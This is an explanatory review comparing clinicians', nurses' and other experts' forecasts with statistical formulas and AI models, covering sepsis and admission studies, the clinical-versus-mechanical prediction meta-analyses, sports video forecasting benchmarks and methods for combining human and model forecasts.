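Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hospitals often screen for it with scores that add up points for signs such as a fast heartbeat or low blood pressure. *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (Knack, Scott and colleagues, 2024) compared these scores with gestalt, a clinician's overall impression of a patient, formed without a scoring rule.

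One study followed critically ill adults who arrived at a Minneapolis hospital between September 2020 and May 2022, excluding those with an obvious problem such as an injury, a stroke or a cardiac arrest. Within 15 minutes of each arrival, an observer asked the treating physician to mark the likelihood that the patient had sepsis on a scale from 0 to 100, then asked again at about 60 minutes. The analysis covered 2,484 patients and 59 senior physicians. The outcome was a sepsis diagnosis in the discharge records, which 275 patients (11%) had.

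| Method | AUC at 15 minutes | Patients with all the data the score needs |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' ratings | 0.90 | – |
| Regression model | 0.84 | – |
| qSOFA | 0.67 | 100% |
| SIRS | 0.67 | 7% |
| SOFA | 0.67 | 2% |
| MEWS | 0.66 | 59% |

The last column comes from The SGEM's *More than a feeling* (2024), a podcast critique of the study. Most patients lacked the blood results that SIRS and SOFA require, so the figures for those two scores are weak evidence of how they perform with complete data. Every patient had the data for qSOFA, so missing data cannot explain its poor performance.

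A better explanation for the scores' poor performance is that nobody designed them to diagnose sepsis on their own. SIRS measures inflammation and SOFA measures organ failure, but a diagnosis also requires a clinician to judge that the patient has an infection. When every patient is critically ill, a measure of severity will not separate those with sepsis from those without it very well.

The regression model came closer to matching the physicians. Knack and colleagues built it with LASSO, a method that shrinks the weights of less useful cues and drops many of them. They fitted it to 80% of the patients and tested it on the other 20%, so its training data included roughly 220 cases of sepsis. The physicians' lead is unlikely to be chance, since their 95% interval (0.88 to 0.92) does not overlap with the model's (0.82 to 0.87). The results at 60 minutes were similar.

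These results come from one well-staffed academic hospital. Morgenstern (2024), in *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis*, notes that its laboratory could return results within 15 minutes, which would give these physicians more information than most have. The advantage was probably small, because in later data from the same research group, only about one in five patients with sepsis had a result for lactate, a blood marker of severe illness, by then, and none had a urine result. Morgenstern also points out that asking physicians about sepsis may have prompted them to consider it, which would have helped them but not the scores.

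### What the physicians got wrong

Pandey, Knack and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same patients in *Factors and outcomes associated with under- and overdiagnosis of sepsis*, counting a rating of 50 or more as a forecast of sepsis. By that standard, at 15 minutes the physicians missed 48 of the 275 cases and raised 333 false alarms.

The ratings were too high to be calibrated probabilities. If they had been calibrated, at least half of the 560 patients rated at 50 or more would have had a discharge diagnosis of sepsis, but 41% did. Low ratings were more trustworthy, since only about 1% of the patients rated below 10 had the diagnosis.

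False alarms were more common for older patients and for those with low blood pressure, low oxygen or an abnormal temperature. These signs accompany many serious illnesses, and physicians may have treated them as more specific to sepsis than they are. Pandey and colleagues found no significant difference in the share of sepsis cases that physicians missed between the groups they examined.

By 60 minutes, physicians had raised their ratings to at least 50 for 25 of the 48 patients they had first missed, and the median rating for those 25 rose from 24 to 82. These patients had higher white blood cell counts than the 23 they still missed, and more of them had urine tests that pointed to infection (28% vs. 9%). Laboratory results probably changed the physicians' minds, though the groups are small.

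Physicians usually acted even when their rating was low. Of the 48 patients missed at first, 88% received antibiotics within three hours. Their median wait was 48 minutes, compared with 38 for the patients whom physicians had rated correctly. Physicians were evidently willing to treat at well below a 50% chance, which makes sense if a missed case is worse than an unnecessary dose. The cutoff of 50 is therefore useful for scoring forecasts but is a poor guide to how physicians act on them.

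### When the judge helps to produce the outcome

A physician's suspicion of sepsis can influence the diagnosis that researchers later use to judge whether the suspicion was correct. A physician who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, starts antibiotics and writes the suspicion in the notes. Other doctors read those notes, and the hospital's coders use the record to assign a discharge diagnosis.

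Suppose 20 patients could reasonably leave hospital with or without a diagnosis of sepsis, and the physician picks ten of them at random as likely cases. If the discharge diagnosis always follows the physician's first opinion, these guesses will look perfectly accurate. A model's apparent accuracy isn't inflated in this way if its predictions are never entered in the notes.

Nobody knows how much this inflated the 0.90. Pandey and colleagues found that patients with higher ratings were more likely to receive antibiotics, so the physicians' views did affect care. They also tried a second definition of sepsis that required codes for infection and organ failure but not the word "sepsis". It is reassuring that the physicians did only modestly worse by this definition, but the codes still come from records that they helped to write.

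Other errors in the outcome data could make the physicians look less accurate than they were. Morgenstern suspects that some "missed" patients developed sepsis later in their stay, although Pandey and colleagues counted only diagnoses that the hospital had marked as present on arrival. Some apparent false alarms may have been correct, because hospitals do not diagnose sepsis in every patient who meets the criteria. Results in this field depend heavily on the definition used. *Diagnostic Errors in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, found reported error rates from 0.57% to 86.2%.

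In *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients* (Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues, 2025), senior physicians in Basel, Switzerland, rated the chance of a bacterial infection after a brief first contact, before any blood tests or scans. All 444 patients had signs of infection and abnormal vital signs. Positive laboratory tests that fitted the clinical picture settled 45% of the diagnoses, and experts who did not know the physicians' ratings decided the rest.

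The physicians had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for C-reactive protein, the best blood marker, and 0.65 for the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. The experts read the patients' charts, which may have reflected the treating physicians' opinions, but the results were similar when Espejo and colleagues kept only the most certain diagnoses. Influence on the outcome therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the Minneapolis physicians' success.

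Formulas have often matched or beaten experts in other fields, but simple clinical scores have a weaker record. Schriger and colleagues reviewed decision aids published in one leading emergency medicine journal between 1998 and 2015. According to the SGEM, only 11% of the studies compared the aid with physicians' judgement. Physicians did better in 29% of those studies and the aid did better in 10%, with most of the rest equal or mixed.

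### Nurses forecasting admission

At the six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, Nover and colleagues required triage nurses to predict, yes or no, whether the hospital would admit each patient. In September and October 2024, 574 nurses made forecasts for 46,912 visits. The researchers compared these forecasts with those of a model trained on records from a set of 1.8 million visits. One part of the model used age, vital signs, past diagnoses, earlier visits and the nurse's urgency rating, and the other used the text of the nurse's triage notes.

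The nurses correctly predicted whether patients would be admitted 81.6% of the time. The model was right 85.4% of the time when the researchers counted any probability above 30% as a predicted admission, and 86.7% of the time with a threshold of 50%. At the 30% threshold, the model both caught more of the admissions and raised fewer false alarms than the nurses, so its lead does not depend on choosing a favorable threshold.

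Armstrong and colleagues found a higher figure, 85.9%, for nurses at a community hospital in Ontario. The rest of the figures show that this does not mean the Ontario nurses were better than the New York nurses or about as good as the New York model.

| Forecasts | Event rate | Correct | Correct if always "no" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York nurses, admission | 19.5% | 81.6% | 80.5% | 64.8% | 85.7% |
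| New York model, admission | 19.5% | 85.4% | 80.5% | 70.8% | 89% |
| Ontario nurses, admission | 13.7% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 36.6% | 93.7% |
| Minneapolis physicians, sepsis | 11.1% | 84.7% | 88.9% | 83% | 85% |

(The New York event rate and the model's specificity follow from the other published figures.)

When an event is uncommon, the percentage of correct forecasts depends mostly on how seldom a judge says "yes". Saying "no" for every patient in Ontario would have been right slightly more often than the nurses were. In New York, the nurses beat the same rule by about one percentage point and the model beat it by about five. The Minneapolis physicians did four points worse than the rule, despite an AUC of 0.90, because a cutoff of 50 produced so many false alarms.

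The lower admission rate explains only part of Ontario's higher accuracy. With Ontario's admission rate and their own sensitivity and specificity, the New York nurses would have been right 82.8% of the time. The rest of the gap arises because the Ontario nurses predicted admission for only about one patient in ten. They missed 11,700 of 18,464 admissions.

Armstrong and colleagues' results for individual complaints show the same effect. Nurses were right about 99% of patients with cuts and puncture wounds because hospitals rarely admit such patients, but they were poor at identifying the few who needed admission. They were right about only 60% of confused patients, but their predictions of admission were far more informative in that group.

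The two studies also defined admission differently. The Ontario study included patients who went home but returned within 30 days and were admitted for any reason, which is hard to predict at triage. Counting only admissions at the original visit raised sensitivity only slightly, to 38.9%, so the broader definition is not the main reason nurses missed admissions.

A nurse's opinion could also influence the doctor who decides on admission, though Armstrong and colleagues say the Ontario forecasts had no immediate effect on emergency care. The forecasts were meant to alert occupational therapists and discharge planners. Nover and colleagues did not track whether their study changed what staff did. A model trained on past admissions reflects the habits of the doctors who made them, including any habit of admitting patients who could have gone home.

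### Does the nurse improve the model's forecast?

Nover and colleagues also combined the two forecasts by turning the model's probability into a "yes" or "no" and adding the nurse's answer as a vote. The combination was right 86.2% of the time, slightly less often than the model alone. They concluded that the nurses' forecasts added nothing.

That conclusion goes too far, because a vote treats a patient with a 51% chance of admission, by the model's estimate, the same as one with a 99% chance. A better method would use the nurse's answer to adjust the model's probability. The nurses said "yes" for 64.8% of the patients whom the hospital admitted and 14.3% of the others, so a "yes" was about 4.5 times as common among admitted patients. If the nurse's answer were independent of everything the model used, a "yes" would raise a 40% chance to 75%, and a "no" would lower it to 21%. The true adjustment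 would be smaller, since the nurse and the model use much of the same information, but it could still be useful for borderline patients.

The model already included a good deal of human input. The nurse's urgency rating was one of its three strongest single predictors, along with age and medical history, and *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* notes that this rating rests partly on the nurse's clinical judgement. Adding the part of the model that used the triage notes raised the AUC from 0.875 to 0.894. Nurses' written observations therefore improved the forecast, even if their final "yes" or "no" did not.

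Nurses' confidence may also be worth recording. Nover and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues in which a simple score forecast admission more accurately than nurses did overall, but less accurately when the nurses felt certain. Cameron and colleagues suggested letting nurses overrule the score in those cases. The New York study could not test this because it recorded nurses' forecasts only as "yes" or "no".

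### Forecasting death from sepsis

An older study is often taken as evidence that machine learning beats doctors. Van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, trained a model on 1,244 patients with sepsis in Maastricht, the Netherlands, to forecast who would die within 31 days. They then compared it with four internal medicine doctors, two of them still in training, on 100 more patients. The model had an AUC of 0.85 and the doctors 0.74.

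The doctors read simulated records containing data from the first two hours and never saw the patients, so the study tested how well they weighed written evidence, not what they could notice at the bedside. Only 13 of the 100 patients died. The model's sensitivity of 92% means it identified 12 of them, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 64% to nearly 100%. The published interval, 87% to 95%, is much too narrow. The p-values for the difference in AUC between the model and the doctors ranged from .03 to .19.

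Death is an objective outcome, but a doctor who expects a patient to die may treat them more aggressively and save them, which makes a good forecast look wrong. In Minneapolis, patients with sepsis died less often when physicians still missed it after an hour (2 of 23) than when they identified it from the start (40 of 227). This was because physicians suspected sepsis more readily in sicker patients. Pandey and colleagues found no link between an early miss and death after adjusting for severity.

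The Maastricht hospital later ran a randomised trial, MARS-ED, of a related model that forecasts 31-day mortality from age, sex and early blood tests. Doctors made a preliminary plan for each patient, and some then saw the model's score. ReachMD, a medical news service, reports an AUC of 0.84 for the model. However, doctors changed the treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients whose scores they saw. An accurate forecast may be of little use if the doctor has already decided what to do, or if the forecast does not suggest a different treatment.

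### Language models in 2026

Language models can read a triage note without special training on a hospital's records. In April 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues published a study in *Science* comparing a language model with two experienced physicians on 76 emergency cases from a Boston hospital. At triage, the model named the correct diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases, and the physicians did so in 50.0% and 55.3%, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. That is a difference of 9 to 13 cases. The physicians were giving second opinions and not treating the patients, and the study tested diagnosis rather than forecasts of what would happen next.

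Tests of triage itself have been less favourable to AI. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with the urgency levels that physicians had given 39,375 patients in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best models chose the same level 61.7% of the time. The physicians' ratings were the standard, so a model's rating counted as wrong if it differed from the physician's, even if it was more accurate.

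In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, a small model, notes on pairs of children and asked which child was more urgently ill. The model was right 73% of the time, and more often when the difference in urgency was large.

Predicting admission is closer to a true forecast, and older models have tended to favour admission. *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation* describes large evaluations in which GPT-4 recommended admission more often than emergency physicians, and *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* (2026) found the same tendency. If the models gave probabilities, a higher threshold for recommending admission might correct much of this. All the models named here are weaker than the best ones now available, so these results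 probably understate what language models can do from a written record.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

The studies differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to say how much each difference matters. The most important is probably the information each side had. The Minneapolis physicians could look at the patient and ask questions, while the regression model had only the measurements recorded so far. Clinicians also draw on a patient's face and posture, according to *Deep Learning for Identification of Acute Illness and Facial Cues of Illness*, and a chart may not mention either. The internists in Maastricht did not have the advantage of seeing the patient.

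The New York model had an advantage because it could use years of past diagnoses and visits that a busy triage nurse may not have time to read. Nover and colleagues cite a study by Hong and colleagues in which adding medical history to triage data raised a model's AUC from 0.88 to 0.93.

How well doctors compare with scores also depends on the outcome, and the Basel study shows this most clearly because the same doctors judged both outcomes in the same patients. The physicians were far better than NEWS at recognising a bacterial infection, but no better at forecasting death within 30 days (AUC 0.84 against 0.83, adjusted for age and sex). Without that adjustment, their yes-or-no answers about death would have had an AUC of only about 0.70. They gave 82 patients more than a 50% chance of dying, and 16 of them died. Death may be harder to judge because an infection is already present when the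 doctor looks, while death weeks later also depends on treatment, other illnesses and luck. However, the physicians rated infection on a scale from 0 to 10, so the two judgements are not fully comparable, and only 29 patients died, so the results for death are imprecise.

The models also differed greatly in strength. The Minneapolis model was trained on about 2,000 patients at one hospital, and it might have matched the physicians if it had been trained on as many records as the New York model. More data is not always necessary, though, since the Maastricht model was trained on only 1,244 patients and did well against doctors who had only the patients' records.

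Training may explain some of the rest. Senior emergency physicians diagnose infections throughout their careers, whereas triage nurses learn to sort patients by urgency, which differs from forecasting admission. The New York nurses prepared for the study by reading a practice notice. The Ontario nurses had no specific training, no feedback on their forecasts and no incentive to be accurate, and their forecasts did not improve over more than five years.

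## Human forecasts compared with formulas and AI models in other fields

In the emergency department, neither people nor models were consistently more accurate. The results favor formulas much more clearly in psychology, hiring and education, where a formula usually forecasts at least as well as people who have the same information. But most of those forecasts concern outcomes months or years away, so the results may not apply to forecasts of the next few minutes. In a 2026 test of forecasts from sports video, people who knew the sport did clearly better than the AI models.

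### Meehl's argument

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgment with statistical rules in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He considered only forecasts with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains that Meehl also required both sides to have the same data. "Clinical" prediction meant whatever an expert does with those data in their head, and "statistical" prediction meant applying the same rule, based on past frequencies, to every case.

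The data could include an expert's own observations, if someone recorded them in a form the rule could use. Meehl was arguing about how to combine information, and he still expected clinicians to collect much of it.

The earliest study he found was Ernest Burgess's 1928 work on parole in Illinois. Burgess gave each prisoner one point for each of 21 favourable factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared the scores with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists.

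| Forecaster | Right when forecasting success on parole | Right when forecasting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Ten or more points | 86% | 51% |

The points barely beat the first psychiatrist at forecasting success and only tied with the second at forecasting violations. But neither psychiatrist did well at both kinds of forecast, and they could answer "uncertain" about difficult cases, while the points gave a forecast for everyone.

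Some psychologists objected to using group statistics to predict what an individual will do. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not have an 80% chance of reoffending, because the causes in that person's life will determine whether he or she reoffends. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this kind of objection by arguing that if every patient were truly unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be useless too.

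### Why scoring by averages favours a formula

Recht argues that statistical rules win almost by definition once everyone agrees to score forecasts by their average accuracy. The reasoning starts by grouping together all the cases with identical recorded data. If a share *p* of a group has the outcome and a forecaster gives the whole group the same probability *f*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

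The second term disappears only when *f* equals *p*, so the best single forecast for a group is the group's own frequency. Suppose 30% of prisoners with a certain record reoffend. A rule that forecasts 30% for all of them scores 0.21. A judge who treats each prisoner as unique might forecast 10% for half of them and 50% for the rest. If the judge can't tell the halves apart, the judge scores 0.25, which is worse than the rule. If the halves do reoffend at 10% and 50%, the judge scores 0.17, which is better than the rule.

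The argument applies only to the best possible rule for the recorded data, and a real formula fitted to a few hundred cases may fall well short of that rule. It also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, and it does not cover a judge who knows something missing from the data.

Meehl accepted that experts sometimes notice important facts that a formula leaves out, and he gave a now famous example. A table of past behaviour gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should lower the forecast to nearly zero. A formula would miss it because broken legs are too rare to be included in the table. Meehl still wanted to count how often an expert who made such exceptions turned out to be right, writing that "we can check up on him actuarially".

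### Wins, losses and ties

The largest meta-analysis comparing human forecasts with formulas is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues. Across 136 studies of human health and behaviour, they found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Recht reports how the results split, along with those of a smaller 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues.

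| Review | Comparisons | Formula clearly better | About equal | Judge clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 | 46% | 48% | Under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

In the larger review, the formula tied with human judges about as often as it beat them, and its share of clear wins was as low as 33% in some of Grove and colleagues' analyses. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* describes the formula as "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the judge. That is accurate, but readers could easily miss how many of the results were ties. Even a tie can be a good reason to use the formula, which is usually cheaper and gives the same answer every time.

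The gap is more consistent in hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts formed an overall judgement of applicants and a formula combined much the same information.

| Outcome | Correlation for the formula | Correlation for the experts |
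|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Results in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Grade point average | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

The formula's predictions account for about 19% of the variation in job performance, and the experts' predictions for about 8%. Before any corrections, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, though in two of those the gaps were only .01 and .02. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings correlated at .74 with later achievement and the formula at .54.

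The uncorrected figures overstate the formulas' accuracy, because many of the studies tested a formula on the same people used to fit it. One sample had 35 workers and at least six cues. In a sample that small, six useless cues would, on average, appear to explain 6/34 of the variation, which is a correlation of about .4. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this. Under their strictest correction, the formulas lost their lead over the experts on two of the five outcomes but did not fall behind on any.

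The experts rarely had less information than the formula, and in many of the studies they had more. One comparison is doubtful because the formula's result and the experts' result come from two separate meta-analyses.

### Live observation and later reviews

Many of the hiring studies involved watching people. Thirteen of the 25 samples include exercises from assessment centres, where assessors rate candidates on simulated work tasks, and three more include interviews. The outcomes forecast in the 25 samples are grades, training results, supervisors' ratings and promotions, not performance in the next minute or day.

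In those studies the formula also depended on human observers, because the scores it combined included their ratings. The clearest example is a 1982 study by Borman, which gave equal weight to ratings from structured interviews and assessment exercises. The total correlated at .39 with results in training, and the assessors' overall judgements correlated at .30. With only 47 people, chance could easily explain that difference, but most of the other differences go the same way. People seem to be good at observing candidates but less good at combining their observations into a forecast.

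Reviews of medical studies are more favorable to human judgment. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, collected 46 comparisons covering 13 medical conditions. Rules and clinicians missed a similar share of diagnoses in 36 of them (78%). The rules missed fewer in only two, and in both they raised more false alarms. Diagnosis concerns a patient's present state, but a 2024 review of forecasts reached a similar conclusion. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* covers 41 studies that compared clinicians with models in predicting what would later happen to patients. Clinicians distinguished patients who would have a given outcome from those who would not about as well as the models, and sometimes better, though 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias.

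The medical results don't necessarily contradict the older ones. Doctors who can examine a patient often know things that a short rule leaves out, so many of these comparisons don't meet Meehl's condition of equal information. But extra information can't be the whole explanation, because the hiring experts often had it too and still did worse. It probably helps only when it bears on the outcome. A patient's grey colour is a strong clue to the next few hours, whereas a candidate's charm in an interview may be a poor guide to their work two years later. If so, judges have their best chance against formulas on short horizons. Nobody seems to have tested that directly by varying the horizon while keeping the judges and cases the same.

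### A football market against a statistical model

Fewer studies score both people and formulas or AI models on short-term forecasts. The 1989 hail experiment did, but the meteorologists worked from recorded features instead of live radar.

In-play football betting allows a comparison under more natural conditions. *Evaluating probabilities for a football in-play betting market* (Dobson and Goddard, 2017) compared betting exchange prices for the exact final score with a statistical model's probabilities over two Premier League seasons.

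The simplest models of this kind assume that each team scores at a steady average rate. Suppose the home team averages 1.5 goals per 90 minutes, the visitors average 1.2, and the home team leads 1–0 with 20 minutes left. The two teams should then score 0.33 and 0.27 more goals on average, or 0.6 in total. The probability that the game ends 1–0 is the chance of no more goals, which is e^(−0.6), or 55%. The probability of 2–0 is 0.33 × 55%, or about 18%.

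If the home team now scores, the probability of 2–0 should rise from 18% to 55%, the probability of 1–0 should drop to zero, and the odds of every other possible score need updating. A red card is harder to handle because it changes both teams' scoring rates, and the model has to estimate the size of that change from the limited number of matches with a red card.

Dobson and Goddard found some discrepancies between the market and the model, especially just after a goal or a red card. Bettors may be slow to reprice a dozen possible scores at once, or the model may oversimplify how teams play after a goal. Gauriot and Page checked prices in the match-winner market against actual results and found that the first prices after most goals were about right. This is a reason not to assume that the model is correct whenever it disagrees with the market.

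### Forecasting a match from video

AI models can now watch part of a match and try to predict what will happen next, as a spectator might. Pan, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SVI-BENCH*, tested this with broadcasts of basketball, soccer and hockey. Each forecasting question came with 3 to 15 minutes of play and asked about something after the end of the clip, such as who would score, how the score would change or which tactics a team would use. The human participants had at least five years' experience of the sport and chose from the same answers as the models.

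| Forecaster | Correct |
|---|---|
| Experienced viewers | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after training on the benchmark | 44.8% |
| Best model without such training | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.2, given a written log of the play in place of video | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.2, given the video | 38.2% |

These percentages would be easier to interpret next to a base rate, because someone who always expects the leading team to stay ahead will get some questions right without understanding the play. The comparison between people and models is still fair, since both answered the same kind of question from the same clips.

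Poor vision explains little of the gap. On questions about what happened in a ten-second clip, a model trained for the task answered 73.9% correctly and people 75.8%. Replacing the video with an accurate log improved GPT-5.2's forecasts by less than four points. Pan and colleagues note that a log may omit things a viewer can see, such as a tired defender, so the result doesn't prove that the model's reasoning was at fault.

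People were also much better than GPT-5.2 at judging when to trust their forecasts. They were right about half the time when their confidence was low and every time when it was high, although the result for high confidence may rest on few answers. GPT-5.2's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong, and averaged 28 points above its accuracy.

The same project asked models to forecast the winner from the video, play-by-play accounts and press reports available up to certain points in a game, such as the end of each quarter. According to Northeastern Global News' *This researcher put AI in the big game*, the models' forecasts were accurate only at the very end. Forecasting the winner gets easier for anyone as a game nears its end, so it would be more useful to compare the models with live betting odds, or with a rule that picks whichever team is ahead at the same moment.

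### Rating players from highlights

*BASKET* (Pan, Zhang and Bertasius, 2025) set a related task that is closer to recognition than forecasting. The task was to rate a basketball player's skills, such as passing and rebounding, relative to others in the same league and season. Each video combined about 50 randomly chosen clips of one player from one season and lasted eight to ten minutes. The correct answers came from experts' records of every event in the games.

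Eleven people rated players as poor, average or excellent on five skills. The most expert raters were right 66% of the time on average, and novices were right 43% of the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. VideoMamba, the best of the nine models tested, was right 41% of the time.

The paper also makes the gap look far bigger than it was by comparing the top person's 72% on three levels with VideoMamba's 28.5% on a harder version of the task with five. With three levels, the average expert scored 25 points higher than the model, and novices barely outscored it.

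The model was also at a disadvantage because it saw only 64 still frames from each video, or about one every eight seconds, so it would typically see one or two frames of each play. A person watching the whole video could see whether each shot went in and keep a rough count. Doubling the number of frames did not help this model, but one that can follow a whole play might do much better. All the models in both video studies are older than the best ones now available, so the results describe the AI of 2025 and early 2026 and do not show that people have a lasting advantage.

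Language models did better against people when the evidence was written. But the models that beat the betting market in long-range forecasts in the 2025 *LLM-as-a-Prophet* benchmark had seen the market's prices, so their forecasts combined human opinion with their analysis of the news. Their result shows that a model can improve on people's forecasts, which is easier than forecasting equally well without them.

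### Averaging a judge and a model

The simplest way to combine a judge with a model is to average their probabilities. The effect on the Brier score follows from a short identity:

score of the average = average of the two scores − ¼ × (average squared gap between the two forecasts)

The average of the two forecasts always scores at least as well as the midpoint of their separate scores. Whether it beats the better forecast depends on how much the two disagree. Suppose the judge scores 0.20 and the model 0.18, where lower is better. If their forecasts typically differ by 30 percentage points, the average scores 0.19 − 0.0225, or about 0.168, and beats both. If they typically differ by only 10 points, it scores about 0.188, which is worse than the model alone. The average and the model score the same when the typical gap is 20 points.

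One reason to record the judge's forecast before showing them the model's is that a judge who has seen the model's figure is likely to move towards it, which leaves less to gain from combining the two. Averaging people's forecasts with those from a simple statistical method improved accuracy in the study of 68 monthly data series, particularly at short horizons.

### Giving the model the judge's rating

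A model can also treat the judge's forecast as one more cue and learn from past cases how much weight it deserves. How much this helps depends on the overlap between the judge and the other cues. If the formula correlates with the outcome at r_f, the judge at r_j, and the two with each other at r_fj, the best weighted combination has a correlation *R* given by

R² = (r_f² + r_j² − 2·r_f·r_j·r_fj) / (1 − r_fj²)

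The table applies this to the job-performance figures from the hiring studies, .44 for the formula and .28 for the experts. The correlations between formula and expert are made up.

| Correlation between formula and expert | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .51 | .52 |
| .3 | .45 | .47 |
| .5 | .42 | .45 |
| .64 | .40 | .44 |

An expert who is much less accurate than the formula can still improve its forecasts by picking up useful information that the formula misses. But if the expert's forecasts correlate .64 with the formula's, they add nothing. Weighting the two equally then lowers the correlation with actual performance from .44 to .40, while a model with well-estimated weights would give the expert's forecasts no weight.

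Estimating those weights requires a record of the judge's past forecasts and how they turned out, which many workplaces don't keep. Specific observations may also be more useful to a model than an overall verdict. In New York, nurses' triage notes improved the admission model, but their yes-or-no votes did not. Similarly, the formulas in the assessment-centre studies did well by combining people's separate ratings. If an employer has too few past cases to estimate the weights, Kuncel and colleagues suggest taking the weights from published research or from the averaged opinions of several experts.

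### Letting the judge overrule the model

Overrides are meant for cases where the judge knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg. In one example, a formula gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema each Friday. If the judge lowers the forecast to zero because of an obstacle that really does keep him home, the Brier score for that Friday improves by 0.81. If the obstacle is imaginary and the true chance is still 90%, the expected score worsens by the same amount. Such overrides therefore improve accuracy only if the judge is right about more than half of them.

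Suppose that real obstacles occur on two Fridays in every 100. A judge who spots both and makes no other changes improves the average score from 0.104 to 0.088. If the judge also raises three false alarms, the average becomes about 0.113, worse than the formula alone. Smaller changes are safer. If the judge lowers the forecast only to 45%, only about a quarter of the overrides need to be right to break even. In general, an override improves the expected Brier score if the event's true frequency in the overridden cases is closer to the judge's figure than to the formula's.

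The hiring evidence suggests that many experts treat too many candidates as exceptions. The experts could give one candidate's work history more weight than another's, and Kuncel and colleagues conclude from earlier research that such departures from a judge's usual weights are typically mistakes. They suspect that assessors respond too strongly to a candidate's personality or demeanour. Overriding a formula looks more promising when the judge is sure. In Cameron's study, nurses' forecasts of admission beat a simple score only when the nurses felt certain.

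Recht warns that algorithmic aids may also erode expertise and cause decision fatigue. A nurse who spends years approving a model's forecasts may get little practice making their own, and so may be less likely to notice the rare patient for whom the model is badly wrong. Meehl's check works for this problem too. If a hospital records each override with the model's original forecast and the outcome, it can learn which kinds of exceptions its staff get right and stop allowing the rest.

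## What separates accurate judges from inaccurate ones

The best predictor of how accurate someone's forecasts will be is how accurate their earlier ones were. Many workplaces don't keep a record of this, in which case it helps to ask whether the setting offers reliable cues and whether the judge has had a real chance to learn them. The judge's confidence is a less reliable guide.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

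Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition often worked well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they examined where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. Both treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a person matches a cue in the situation to a pattern in memory and recalls the answer.

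On that view, an intuition deserves trust only if the setting contains cues with a stable relationship to the outcome and the judge has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them.

An activity can meet the first condition even when its outcomes are uncertain. In poker, for example, a skilled player can recognise good bets even though many of them lose. The stock market doesn't meet the condition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. Much the same applies to a football bettor trying to beat the in-play odds.

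People can also be skilled at only part of their job. A 1992 review of professions with and without genuine expertise lists nurses and physicians in both groups, because they do some tasks well and others badly. Weather forecasters are better at routine forecasts of temperature and rain than at forecasting hail.

A weakness of this account is that researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues. Colleagues can agree and still be wrong, as the classroom observers were about which teachers were effective. It can also be hard to tell in advance how predictable a setting is. A judge who seems to meet both conditions therefore still needs testing.

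### Why quick outcomes often teach little

Short horizons should help with the second condition. A spectator who forecasts a free throw sees the result within seconds, while someone who forecasts a political crisis may wait years. But a quick outcome helps only if the judge learns of it. A triage nurse may never hear whether the hospital admitted a patient. The Ontario nurses, who got no feedback on their forecasts, did not improve in more than five years. Employers see how the people they hired perform, but not how the people they rejected would have performed.

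Feedback can also mislead judges. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own forecasts come true. A milder version may occur when a physician's suspicion of sepsis influences the diagnosis that later appears to confirm it.

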